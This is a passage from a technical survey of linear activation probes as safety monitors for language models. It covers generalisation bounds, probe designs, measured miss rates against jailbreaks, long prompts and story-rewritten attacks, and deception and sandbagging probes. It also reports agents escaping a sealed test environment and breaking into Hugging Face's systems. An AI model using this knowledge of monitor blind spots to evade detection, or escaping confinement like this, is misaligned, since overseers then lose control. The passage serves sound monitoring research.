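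V may still be a useful diagnostic where the theorem does not apply. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, dividing the margins by an estimate of V separated the network trained on random labels from the one trained on correct labels, even though the estimate came from training pictures. Margins scaled this way also predicted test performance better than other margin measures in six of eight groups of image classifiers from a 2020 competition.

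### Bounds on next-token loss

Several recent papers derive generalisation bounds for language models themselves. These bounds limit a model's next-token prediction error on new text, so they do not apply to a probe on the model's activations.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) write in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* that Lotfi and colleagues had earlier obtained non-vacuous bounds by compressing a model's weights, which substantially reduced its performance. Lotfi and colleagues also mixed a small share α of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. This keeps the loss finite, because every token in a vocabulary of size V then has a probability of at least α/V. With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the loss cannot exceed 18.9 bits per token. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so any bound below that counts as non-vacuous.

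Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep the model's weights unchanged and replace the activations at one layer with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. If P of the dictionary's m features are enough for nearly all texts, the bound has to cover only the possible choices of P features, and the logarithm of the number of choices is at most P ln(em/P). On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, the bound became non-vacuous with about 50,000 samples.

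The model and the autoencoder are both frozen before this calculation starts, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to held-out text would give a tighter bound. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this, but argue that their bound links generalisation to the structure of the activations. With P = 10,000, m = 25,000, 50,000 samples, and the same vocabulary and α as before, the finite-list bound adds about 8.2 bits to the measured loss, while Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.1 bits. Their samples are random stretches of text from a fixed dataset, so the certificate applies to that dataset rather than to new documents.

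In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) treat whole documents as the independent units and prove how quickly a transformer's excess loss falls as the number and length of the training documents grow. The result assumes that the text comes from a particular statistical model, which they offer as a starting point for analysis rather than a realistic generator of text. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible training loss, though they note an extra term could allow for imperfect training.

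However good such a bound is, a model with a low next-token loss may still store a concept in a form that a linear probe can't read accurately. Suppose one model stores a concept c, which is +1 or −1, in a single entry of its activation, while a second stores the pair (a, ac), where a is +1 or −1 at random. The second model's next layers can multiply the two entries to recover c, so both models can make identical predictions. A linear probe reads c perfectly from the first model, but its accuracy on the second is at most 75%, because a hyperplane can correctly classify at most three of the four equally common combinations.

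### Whether a good linear probe exists

The classical bounds limit the gap between training error and true error, but none of them guarantees that an accurate probe exists. If the concept is not linearly readable, both errors can be high. Most conceivable concepts are not linearly readable, since Cover's formula implies that practically none of the ways to divide 100,000 texts into two groups are linearly separable in 4,096 dimensions.

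The usual reason to expect good probes for meaningful concepts is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

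where zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the text and aⱼ is a fixed vector for that feature. Linear accessibility means that every feature i also has a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is within some small ε of zᵢ.

The score bᵢ·h is the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all j, so an accurate probe needs bᵢ·aᵢ close to 1 and a small response to the other features present. The vectors aⱼ don't have to be at right angles to each other. For example, if a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), the probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) read both features without error.

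With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, and the number of features present at once matters. Suppose a model has m features, of which at most k are present in any text. If the decoder may be non-linear, classical results on compressed sensing show that a constant times k ln(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover all the features exactly. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least a constant times (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) dimensions, and that a constant times k² ln m is enough. For a million features with 100 present at once, ignoring the constants, about 900 dimensions are enough for non-linear decoding, while linear probes need at least 20,000, and 138,000 are enough. A model could therefore represent every feature linearly and still have features that no linear probe reads reliably.

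The sufficient number of dimensions comes from choosing the feature directions at random. Two random unit vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each feature can have its own random vector, which also serves as its probe. If every pair of vectors has an inner product below ε/k, then k other features together change a probe's score by less than ε.

To prove that linear probes need so many dimensions, Garg and colleagues arrange the responses bᵢ·aⱼ in an m × m table, which has rank at most d, and scale it so that the diagonal is close to 1. A known result implies that a low-rank table of this kind must have a large entry off the diagonal, and the same holds for every sufficiently large subset of the features. Turán's theorem from graph theory then shows that some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign.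 In a text that contains exactly those k features, the responses add up and the probe fails.

The result also holds for features that are present or absent and for probes with a threshold, which is the engineer's case. Adding a bias and an order-preserving activation function does not help either.

These theorems are too pessimistic for an engineer who needs a single monitor. They require every feature to be readable in every possible combination of k features, while the engineer needs to read only one feature and can accept a few errors. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 other features present, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a threshold of 1/2 gives the wrong answer less than 0.1% of the time if the combinations are random. With 1,000 other features, the error rate rises to about 16%. But features in real text do not combine at random, and the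 probe will make more mistakes if the features that interfere with it tend to occur together.

Garg and colleagues also show that a probe can read a feature accurately even when the probe's vector is almost at right angles to the vector that represents the feature. Their construction adds one shared vector to every aⱼ and a different shared vector to every bⱼ. Both shared vectors can be long and still change the scores little, because they are nearly at right angles to each other and to all the other vectors.

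Suppose a feature is either present or absent, and bᵢ·h is always within ε of 1 when it is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent. A threshold of 1/2 then gives a margin of at least (1/2 − ε)/‖bᵢ‖. This guarantee is weak when bᵢ is long, so an accurate probe may exist but still need many labels to find. When all the aⱼ and bⱼ have lengths close to 1 and ε is small, Garg and colleagues prove that each probe vector bᵢ must point in nearly the same direction as its feature's vector aᵢ.

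The linear representation hypothesis remains open. Garg and colleagues cite work that proposes non-linear representations, including a study of how language models use trigonometry to do addition. A linear probe can still work on some non-linear structure. If a model arranged the days of the week around a circle, a line could separate Monday or the weekend from the other days, because each is a single stretch of the circle. But no line could separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

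In *The Probe Paradigm*, Rege (2024) sets out a formal framework for probing generative models, with results on sample complexity and the worst-case limits of probing. Rege concludes that a comprehensive audit of a complex model may be hard even with full access to its activations. Probing for a single concept is easier, since an engineer can fit a probe and measure its error on held-out texts.

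## How probes are used to monitor models

The bounds so far treat each example as a single activation. A deployed monitor gets an activation for every token of a conversation and has to combine them into one decision. The simplest method keeps the probe linear but can fail badly on long texts, so researchers have developed non-linear alternatives. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the research programme LASR Labs have published studies of such monitors. The studies report measured performance but give no formal bound on a monitor's error rate.

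### From activations to an alarm

The monitor takes the activation hₜ of each token t at one layer and computes the score sₜ = w·hₜ + b. A fixed rule combines the scores into one number. If that number exceeds the threshold τ, the system acts, for example by blocking the reply, queuing the conversation for human review, or passing it to a slower and more accurate classifier.

Some monitors score only the prompt. Others also score the reply as the model writes it, which lets them stop a harmful answer partway through but requires them to score unfinished text.

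A probe needs little compute because it reuses activations the model has already produced. Scoring one activation with 4,096 entries takes about 8,200 additions and multiplications. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe reading all 46 layers of a model this wide needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe loses this advantage if a second copy of the model has to be run just to produce the activations, because that adds the compute of the whole model.

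### Combining the token scores

The table shows five rules for a text of T tokens.

| Rule | Score for the whole text | Linear in a fixed summary of the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/T) Σ sₜ | Yes, the average activation |
| Last token | the score of token T | Yes, the last activation |
| Moving average with maximum | max over t of eₜ, where eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 | No |
| Attention | Σ aₜ(v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q·hᵤ) | No |
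| Maximum per head | Σⱼ (max over t of vⱼ·hₜ) | No |

The engineer's probe uses the mean, so every bound for linear classifiers covers it, with R as the largest norm of an average activation. The bounds also cover a probe on the last token. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried appending a question to each prompt, asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, and probing the question's last token. This only changes the feature map, so the bounds still hold. But the model must process the extra tokens, which by their illustrative estimate adds 3% to its compute, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary probe.

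Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes short passages. Suppose harmful tokens score +10 and all others −1. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 100 others has a mean score of 4.5. With the same 100 harmful tokens and 100,000 others, the mean is −0.99.

Taking the maximum of a moving average lets a short harmful passage raise the score wherever it occurs, because with α = 0.5 the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared this rule with a plain mean on prompts about biological weapons, using a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They fitted the probes to about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on harmless prompts and about 6,500 harmful ones, including some by people who had tried to break an earlier system. They scored each method on the attacks it caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The mean probe did worse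 than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which used 0.6% as much compute as the largest. The moving-average probe scored between classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the largest. Nobody attacked the probes directly in this study, and the researchers warn that the probes might be less robust to such attacks.

Because of the maximum, the moving-average rule is not a linear classifier. But if it averages the raw scores, the counting argument behind the VC bound still works. Each eₜ is the score of a weighted average of activations, and the monitor's verdict on a text depends only on which side of the hyperplane these averages fall. With n texts of at most T tokens, there are at most nT averages, so the monitor can label the texts in at most Π(nT) ways. For 100,000 labelled texts in 4,096 dimensions, taking the maximum over 1,000 positions raises the middle term of the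 VC bound from 0.59 to 0.95. The guarantee gets weaker but does not disappear. The training error in the bound must then be the error of the maximum rule, even if the engineer fitted w using the mean. (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 before averaging, and the argument does not cover that version.)

An attention probe has two fitted vectors, v, which scores each token, and q, which sets the token's weight. The engineer fits both to the same labels, so the weighted average of the activations is not a feature map independent of the sample, and the generalisation bounds for linear probes don't apply. If she fixed q before looking at the labels, the probe would be linear in that average. The probe still takes little compute to run, because the monitor only has to keep running totals for the numerator and denominator of its score.

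Kramár and colleagues tested versions of the last two rules that are further from linear, because they first pass each activation through a small neural network. These versions also use several "heads", each with its own fitted vectors, and add up the results. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to held-out conversations, covers all these rules because it makes no assumption about how a classifier works.

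### From short prompts to long ones

The most detailed public evidence on these rules comes from a study by Kramár and colleagues of prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyber-attacks. Such prompts are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. For each design, they fitted probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. They also used the validation data to set the threshold.

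The researchers deliberately tested the probes on different kinds of data from those used for fitting and validation. For example, the ordinary traffic for training came from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic for testing came from another. The largest change was in length. The training and validation prompts for these probes were short, while the long test prompts had up to a million tokens. The researchers made the long prompts by placing short requests before, after or between large collections of public code.

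Attacks are rare in real traffic, so each probe design was judged by a weighted average of its error rates. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks had a weight of 5, and the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions had a weight of 2.

| Error rate on test data (%) | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | Rolling attention | AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
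|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 13.55 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 1.72 | 0.7 |
| False alarms: security questions | 11.41 | 16.78 | 10.07 | 6.71 | 5.37 | 14.09 |
| False alarms: security conversations | 8.20 | 75.41 | 3.28 | 11.48 | 6.56 | 19.67 |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.69 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 8.58 | 9.74 | 8.58 |
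| Missed: long attacks | 99.13 | 1.73 | 87.88 | 3.03 | 4.76 | 6.06 |
| Missed: multi-turn attacks | 63.32 | 5.41 | 35.91 | 26.25 | 32.05 | 13.51 |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 2.41 | 11.28 | 8.74 |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56 | 14.15 | 43.39 | 42.46 | 27.61 | 20.65 |
| Weighted error | 6.18 | 8.63 | 3.53 | 2.64 | 2.53 | 2.04 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.)

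The mean probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The attention probe did little better on long attacks, probably because its weights always sum to 1 and a million harmless tokens can outweigh a short request. The moving average with a maximum caught nearly all the long attacks but raised false alarms on 14% of ordinary long prompts. Taking a maximum usually causes more false alarms on longer prompts, since every extra token is another chance for a high score. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt with 1,000 positions would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one with 900,000 positions 59% of the time.

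The probe designs that worked best on long texts rely on evidence from a small part of the text. Rolling attention computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. They found another design with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the final one uses the highest and lowest values of several learned scores. The search used feedback from some long prompts, so its result on long texts is slightly less independent than the others. An ordinary attention probe trained directly on long prompts had a weighted error of 2.38%, but cost 22 times as much to train.

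The table may exaggerate how much worse linear probes are. On a set of public classification tasks, linear probes trained with the same set-up had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression from earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. A better-fitted linear probe might have done better on short attacks, but it would still dilute a short request in a million tokens.

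According to the paper's text, one variant of rolling attention outperforms all the language models tested, but the variant's reported weighted error is 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the test sets also seem to have been small. Every reported false alarm rate on security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the test set contained 61 of these conversations. For a sample of that size, Hoeffding's inequality puts the 95% upper confidence bound 16 percentage points above the measured rate, so the true rate for rolling attention could be as high as 27%, even on conversations of the same kind.

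Kramár and colleagues say their work does not fully address jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. Rolling attention missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. They also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. The error rates in the table are for the research probes, and the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini may do better or worse.

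### Detection at a low false positive rate

A probe used alone can rank texts well and still miss many of the cases it is meant to detect when its false positive rate is kept low. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm, such as those about medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o, using activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false positive rate of 1% the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language model they compared it with detected 55%.

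Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes and these rates hold in real use. Among a million conversations, the probe would detect 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and raise 9,990 false alarms, so about 24 in 25 alarms would be false. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used as the only monitor where false alarms directly affect users.

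Real conversations may be harder to classify than these test sets. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers discarded examples that it scored as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. Human annotators largely agreed with the remaining labels, but a deployed monitor has to score the ambiguous cases too. Particular words also misled the probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so once the researchers removed the word "emergency".

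A few labelled examples from the setting where a probe will run can help a lot. Adding 32 examples from the test datasets' development splits clearly improved the probes' mean AUROC, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Training on these examples together with the synthetic data worked better than training on them alone.

McKenzie and colleagues also cite *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues from the same year, as evidence that probes can detect deception reliably across diverse datasets. Natarajan and colleagues later measured poor transfer, so this may not hold for every deception probe.

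### Asking a second classifier

False alarms matter less if they only trigger a second check. In a cascade, the probe scores every case, and a classifier that needs more compute runs only on the cases the probe forwards. If the probe uses C₁ units of compute per case, the second classifier uses C₂, and the probe forwards a fraction f of cases, the average compute per case is C₁ + fC₂. When C₁ is tiny compared with C₂, forwarding 5% of cases takes about a twentieth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything.

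Kramár and colleagues classify prompts that score below one threshold as harmless and those that score above a higher threshold as attacks, and send the rest to a language model to classify. They prove that an efficient procedure finds the best trade-off between cost and error that such thresholds can achieve on a given set of examples, but the proof does not cover new examples. One combination of their rolling attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The combination with the lowest error sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. The advantage over Flash alone is uncertain because most of the error bars overlap and the researchers drew the trade-off curve by trying thresholds on the test data.

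McKenzie and colleagues instead send a second classifier the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average the scores from the probe and the second classifier. This generally worked better than the probe alone, even when the second classifier was weaker than the probe, presumably because the two made different mistakes. But their test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, the median score comes from an ordinary low-stakes conversation, and this rule would send the second classifier mostly easy cases. A company would therefore have to choose the range of uncertain scores differently.

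In Anthropic's system, a probe passes every exchange that scores above a threshold to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, meaning its verdicts did not affect users. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the combined score would have led to a refusal in 0.05% of all exchanges.

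In a cascade of this kind, the second classifier checks only inputs that reach the probe's threshold. If the probe misses 5% of attacks, the cascade misses at least 5%, however good the second classifier is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a cascade to cut the computation needed for monitoring more than tenfold, without a significant loss of accuracy on their test data, but they warn that attackers may find the first stage easier to fool than the full classifier.

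### Judging a reply before it is finished

Anthropic's 2026 probe scores every token as the model writes its reply, but each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. If every token inherits the label of its exchange, ordinary logistic regression pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph.

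Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first average the scores over the latest 16 tokens. They then weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the averaged score, so that the positions that look most harmful get the most weight. If an exchange has two positions, with averaged scores of −4 and +4, the weights are 0.0003 and 0.9997. The low score at the first position then adds almost nothing to the loss if the exchange is harmful, while the high score at the second adds nearly the full 4.02 if the exchange is harmless. This weighting suits a monitor that can block a reply because of a single high score. The weighted loss is not convex, so fitting may end in a local minimum, but a bound that holds for every w still applies.

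The averaging and the weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. Reading all the layers also helped. With a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate was about 1.4% on roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts when the threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public dataset. This nearly matched the Haiku classifier, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked much better than using either alone. When serving replies, the researchers replaced the 16-token average with a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

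The classical bounds are looser for a probe that reads every layer. On the 46-layer model in the cost example, such a probe would have 188,417 parameters, and the VC bound would be vacuous even with 100,000 training examples. The researchers used only about a quarter of their training data because more did not improve the probe. This suggests that, by that point, the probe was limited mainly by the kind of examples or by the limits of a linear score, rather than by the number of examples, which is what the bounds address.

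Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the complete system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability and no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. In an earlier cascade without a probe, testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. If attempts were independent and the two systems were equally vulnerable, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time, so the result is weak evidence that the probe made the system harder to break.

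The evidence on compute savings is much stronger. The new system adds 3.5% of the compute that Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers added. Anthropic's summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, puts the added compute at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original system. The paper compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original system. But it also lists 0.073% for a later version of the older design and 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. The probe greatly reduced the compute needed for monitoring, but other changes contributed at least as much to the lower refusal rate.

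### Monitors in use

Anthropic uses probes to flag problems before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (November 2026). OpenAI also uses them to monitor its own models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which activation probes form the first layer. Other models then review the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, further AI agents can examine the full record, and people respond to the most serious alerts.

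OpenAI tested this system on a recording of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These are OpenAI's own figures for the whole system, so they do not show how much the probes contributed. The replay is also weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI built the expanded system after the July incident and knew what had happened.

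## Why a probe that works on one dataset fails on another

A low error on held-out examples guarantees a probe's accuracy only on data from the same distribution. On data from another distribution, a probe can fail because no linear classifier is accurate on both, or because one exists but the training data gave no reason to choose it over others. Experiments on language models mostly point to the second cause. Remedies may therefore be possible, but each relies on an assumption about the new data.

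### What a margin covers

Suppose the new activations are the old ones, each shifted by the same vector s, and the labels stay the same. Every score then changes by w·s. If w has length 1, a score is a signed distance from the hyperplane, so the probe's prediction stays the same on every example whose margin exceeds |w·s|.

The effect of a shift s depends heavily on its direction. If s points in a random direction, (w·s)² averages ‖s‖²/d, so scores typically change by ‖s‖/√d. With d = 4,096, that is 1/64 of the shift's length, and the change exceeds 1/16 of the length less than once in 10,000 cases. A shift along w changes scores by its full length. Suppose every example lies at least 5 from the hyperplane. A random shift of length 50 typically changes the scores by 0.8, too little to change any classification, while a shift of length 50 along w changes them by 50.

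Datasets usually differ in systematic ways. If the deceptive answers in the training data tended to be longer than the honest ones, fitting gives w a component along whatever direction encodes length. Suppose that component is 0.6. If the answers in the new data are all much longer and their activations move by 50 in the length direction, every score rises by 0.6 × 50 = 30, and the probe may classify nearly every answer as deceptive.

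If the engineer knows that the shift will change no score by more than κ, she can still bound the probe's error. The probe can misclassify a shifted example only if it misclassified the original or the original's score was within κ of the decision threshold. If 30 of 1,000 held-out examples meet one of these conditions, the error on the shifted data is at most 6.9% with 95% confidence. The shift can differ from example to example.

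We cannot determine κ from unlabelled new data. Suppose deceptive answers score 5 on average, honest ones score −5, and half the training examples are deceptive, so the overall average is 0. If the overall average on the new data is −4, every score may have dropped by 4, or the two class averages may be unchanged and only 10% of the new answers deceptive.

Typing errors shift activations without changing the label. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured this shift in Llama 3.1 8B and found that a typo rotates an activation but hardly changes its length. Rotating an activation of length R through an angle θ moves it by 2R sin(θ/2). A typo ten tokens before the end of a prompt rotated the activation at the end by 4.7° on average, which is a move of 0.08R. If an example has a margin of R/10, a move of that size in any direction leaves the probe's classification unchanged.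 Replacing a final question mark with a full stop rotated the activation by 7.9°, a move of 0.14R. With the same margin, the classification then stays the same only if the move takes the activation less than R/10 along w towards the decision boundary.

David and colleagues also fitted a linear probe for malicious prompts and added about three small typing errors to each test prompt. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a 1% false positive rate, the share of malicious prompts it detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Most of the errors were near the end of the prompt, where this probe read its activation. The detection rate of a linear probe on the average of the last 16 tokens fell by only 0.9 points.

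### A bound for two distributions

Most changes of dataset are more complicated than a shift. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, gave a bound that covers any two distributions. Call the one that supplied the training data the source and the one the probe meets in use the target. For every linear classifier,

target error ≤ source error + ½ divergence + joint error.

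The joint error, written λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single linear classifier can achieve. Two linear classifiers can disagree at different rates on the source and the target. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of linear classifiers, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The proof needs only a few steps. Let h be the probe and h* the classifier with the smallest joint error.

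1. If h mislabels a target example, then either h* mislabels it too or h and h* disagree on it. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target.
2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence.
3. They disagree on a source example only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

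Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to the joint error λ. If the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 15%.

The divergence is at its maximum if a linear classifier can tell the two datasets apart. A second linear classifier, with its hyperplane far from all the data, can give every example the source's label. The two classifiers disagree on every target example and on no source example, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound is vacuous. If the first classifier misclassifies 1% of each dataset, half the divergence is still at least 0.98. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) describes a low divergence as the classifiers' "incapacity" to detect a difference between the domains.

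Real datasets are often this easy to tell apart. Saglam and colleagues separated abstracts from different scientific fields almost perfectly. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) plotted activations from seven question-answering datasets in two dimensions and found that most of the datasets formed distinct clusters. An answer's position on the plot depended more on its dataset than on whether it was correct.

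The engineer should estimate the divergence by testing the dataset classifier on held-out examples, since a hyperplane can separate two small samples even if both come from the same distribution. The divergence may also be large when no hyperplane separates the datasets. For example, suppose the source lies in a flat slab and the target lies on both sides of it. No single hyperplane separates them, but two parallel hyperplanes along the slab's faces define classifiers that disagree on all of the source and none of the target.

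A probe can still work on the target dataset when the bound is vacuous. For example, if the target is the source shifted a long way at right angles to the probe's weight vector w, the divergence is at its maximum but the probe's error is unchanged. This is because the divergence is computed from whichever pair of classifiers has the largest change in disagreement between the two datasets, while the proof needs only the change in disagreement between h and h*.

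A large joint error λ, by contrast, does mean that a probe with low source error will fail on the target. Since λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single probe can achieve, every probe has a target error of at least λ minus its source error. With λ = 40% and a source error of 2%, the target error is at least 38%. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) also states that a source-trained classifier can never be approximately correct on the target when the joint error is large. The engineer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled text, but she needs target labels to estimate λ.

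### Does a shared probe exist?

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to answers from role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.706 on a simulated trader's report after an insider trade, 0.874 on the trader's reply when asked to confirm what happened, and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. Probes fitted to part of each of these datasets and tested on the rest reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively, so a linear probe can detect deception from the target activations.

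Those target-trained probes might fail on the role-play data, so Yoo and Skapars looked for a probe that learned its weights from role-play alone and still worked on the targets. They took the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the perpendicular directions with the most variance. They added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the AUROC on labelled target examples after refitting the weights to the role-play data. They stopped when no component improved the AUROC by more than 0.001.

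The search selected 8 to 15 components, depending on the target. On target examples kept out of the search, the resulting probes did nearly as well as the target-trained probes, scoring 0.929 on the trader's report and 0.832 on sandbagging. This suggests that the joint error is small, but for that to be true the restricted probe must also do well on role-play. It probably does, because Yoo and Skapars fitted it to role-play data.

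An engineer cannot use this search in practice because it needs target labels, and with those she could fit a probe directly. Yoo and Skapars treat its result as an upper bound on how well a source-trained probe can transfer. The bound is rough because adding components one at a time may miss the best combination.

The components that would transfer were hard to identify from the role-play data. Those with the largest weights in the source-trained probe transferred about as badly as the full probe. Those with the most variance matched the search only on the trader's confirmation, where the original probe already did well. Even the components with the largest weights in a target-trained probe scored below chance on sandbagging when their weights were learned from role-play, perhaps because some of them relate to deception in opposite ways in the two datasets.

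David and colleagues' data on malicious prompts allow a firmer conclusion about the joint error. They assembled 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. When the training and test prompts came from all 29, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and an accuracy above 99%. They then followed a protocol from Fomin (2026), training the probe on 28 datasets and testing it on the remaining one, for each dataset in turn. Accuracy over all the prompts fell to 77.5%. The mean AUROC fell to 0.814, but this mean covers only the seven datasets that contain both harmless and malicious prompts, and AUROC varied widely among them.

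One of the seven is BIPIA, a collection of 15,000 prompts, most of which have malicious instructions hidden in emails, code or tables. The probe fitted to all 29 datasets mislabelled under 1% of the 168,440 prompts, or fewer than 1,685. Even if all these mistakes were in BIPIA, they would be only 11% of it, so the joint error for BIPIA and the other 28 datasets is at most about 0.11. Yet the probe fitted without BIPIA mislabelled 60% of it. A single probe could therefore label all 29 datasets with few errors, but fitting to the other 28 did not produce it.

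The drop in performance on new datasets may arise because 22 of the 29 datasets in the collection contain only harmless or only malicious prompts, so a probe can often get the label right by recognising the dataset. A classifier that only recognised the dataset and gave its more common label would be right on about 93% of the prompts, but it would have no basis for labelling prompts from a new dataset. In one dataset of harmless conversations involving tool use, all five probe designs that David and colleagues tested flagged more than 97% of the examples. Dataset recognition may not fully explain the drop, however. According to David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, Fomin looked for dataset-specific shortcuts among the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that they did not causally account for it.

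### The dispute over a single truth direction

Azizian and colleagues argue against the claim that a model has one direction for truth, which would work even on datasets nobody has tried. This is a stronger claim than that one probe can work on a set of known datasets. They fitted probes to predict whether a model had answered correctly, using questions on general knowledge, reading, biology and maths. Probes for three general-knowledge datasets worked on one another's data, but most other pairs transferred poorly. The cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors was mostly below 0.5, and pairs with a higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

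"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these cosines. The probes on Qwen2.5 7B have 3,584 weights, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so a cosine of 0.4 would mean that two probes are far more similar than chance would explain. Noise from small samples also lowers the cosine, so the right baseline for two tasks is the cosine between probes fitted to separate halves of one task.

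Azizian and colleagues also found that a single probe fitted to all seven datasets did only slightly worse than seven separate ones. Adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well. They take this as evidence that the directions barely overlap, because overlapping directions would interfere when added. But adding seven identical directions would also do no harm, so the result is consistent with both cases.

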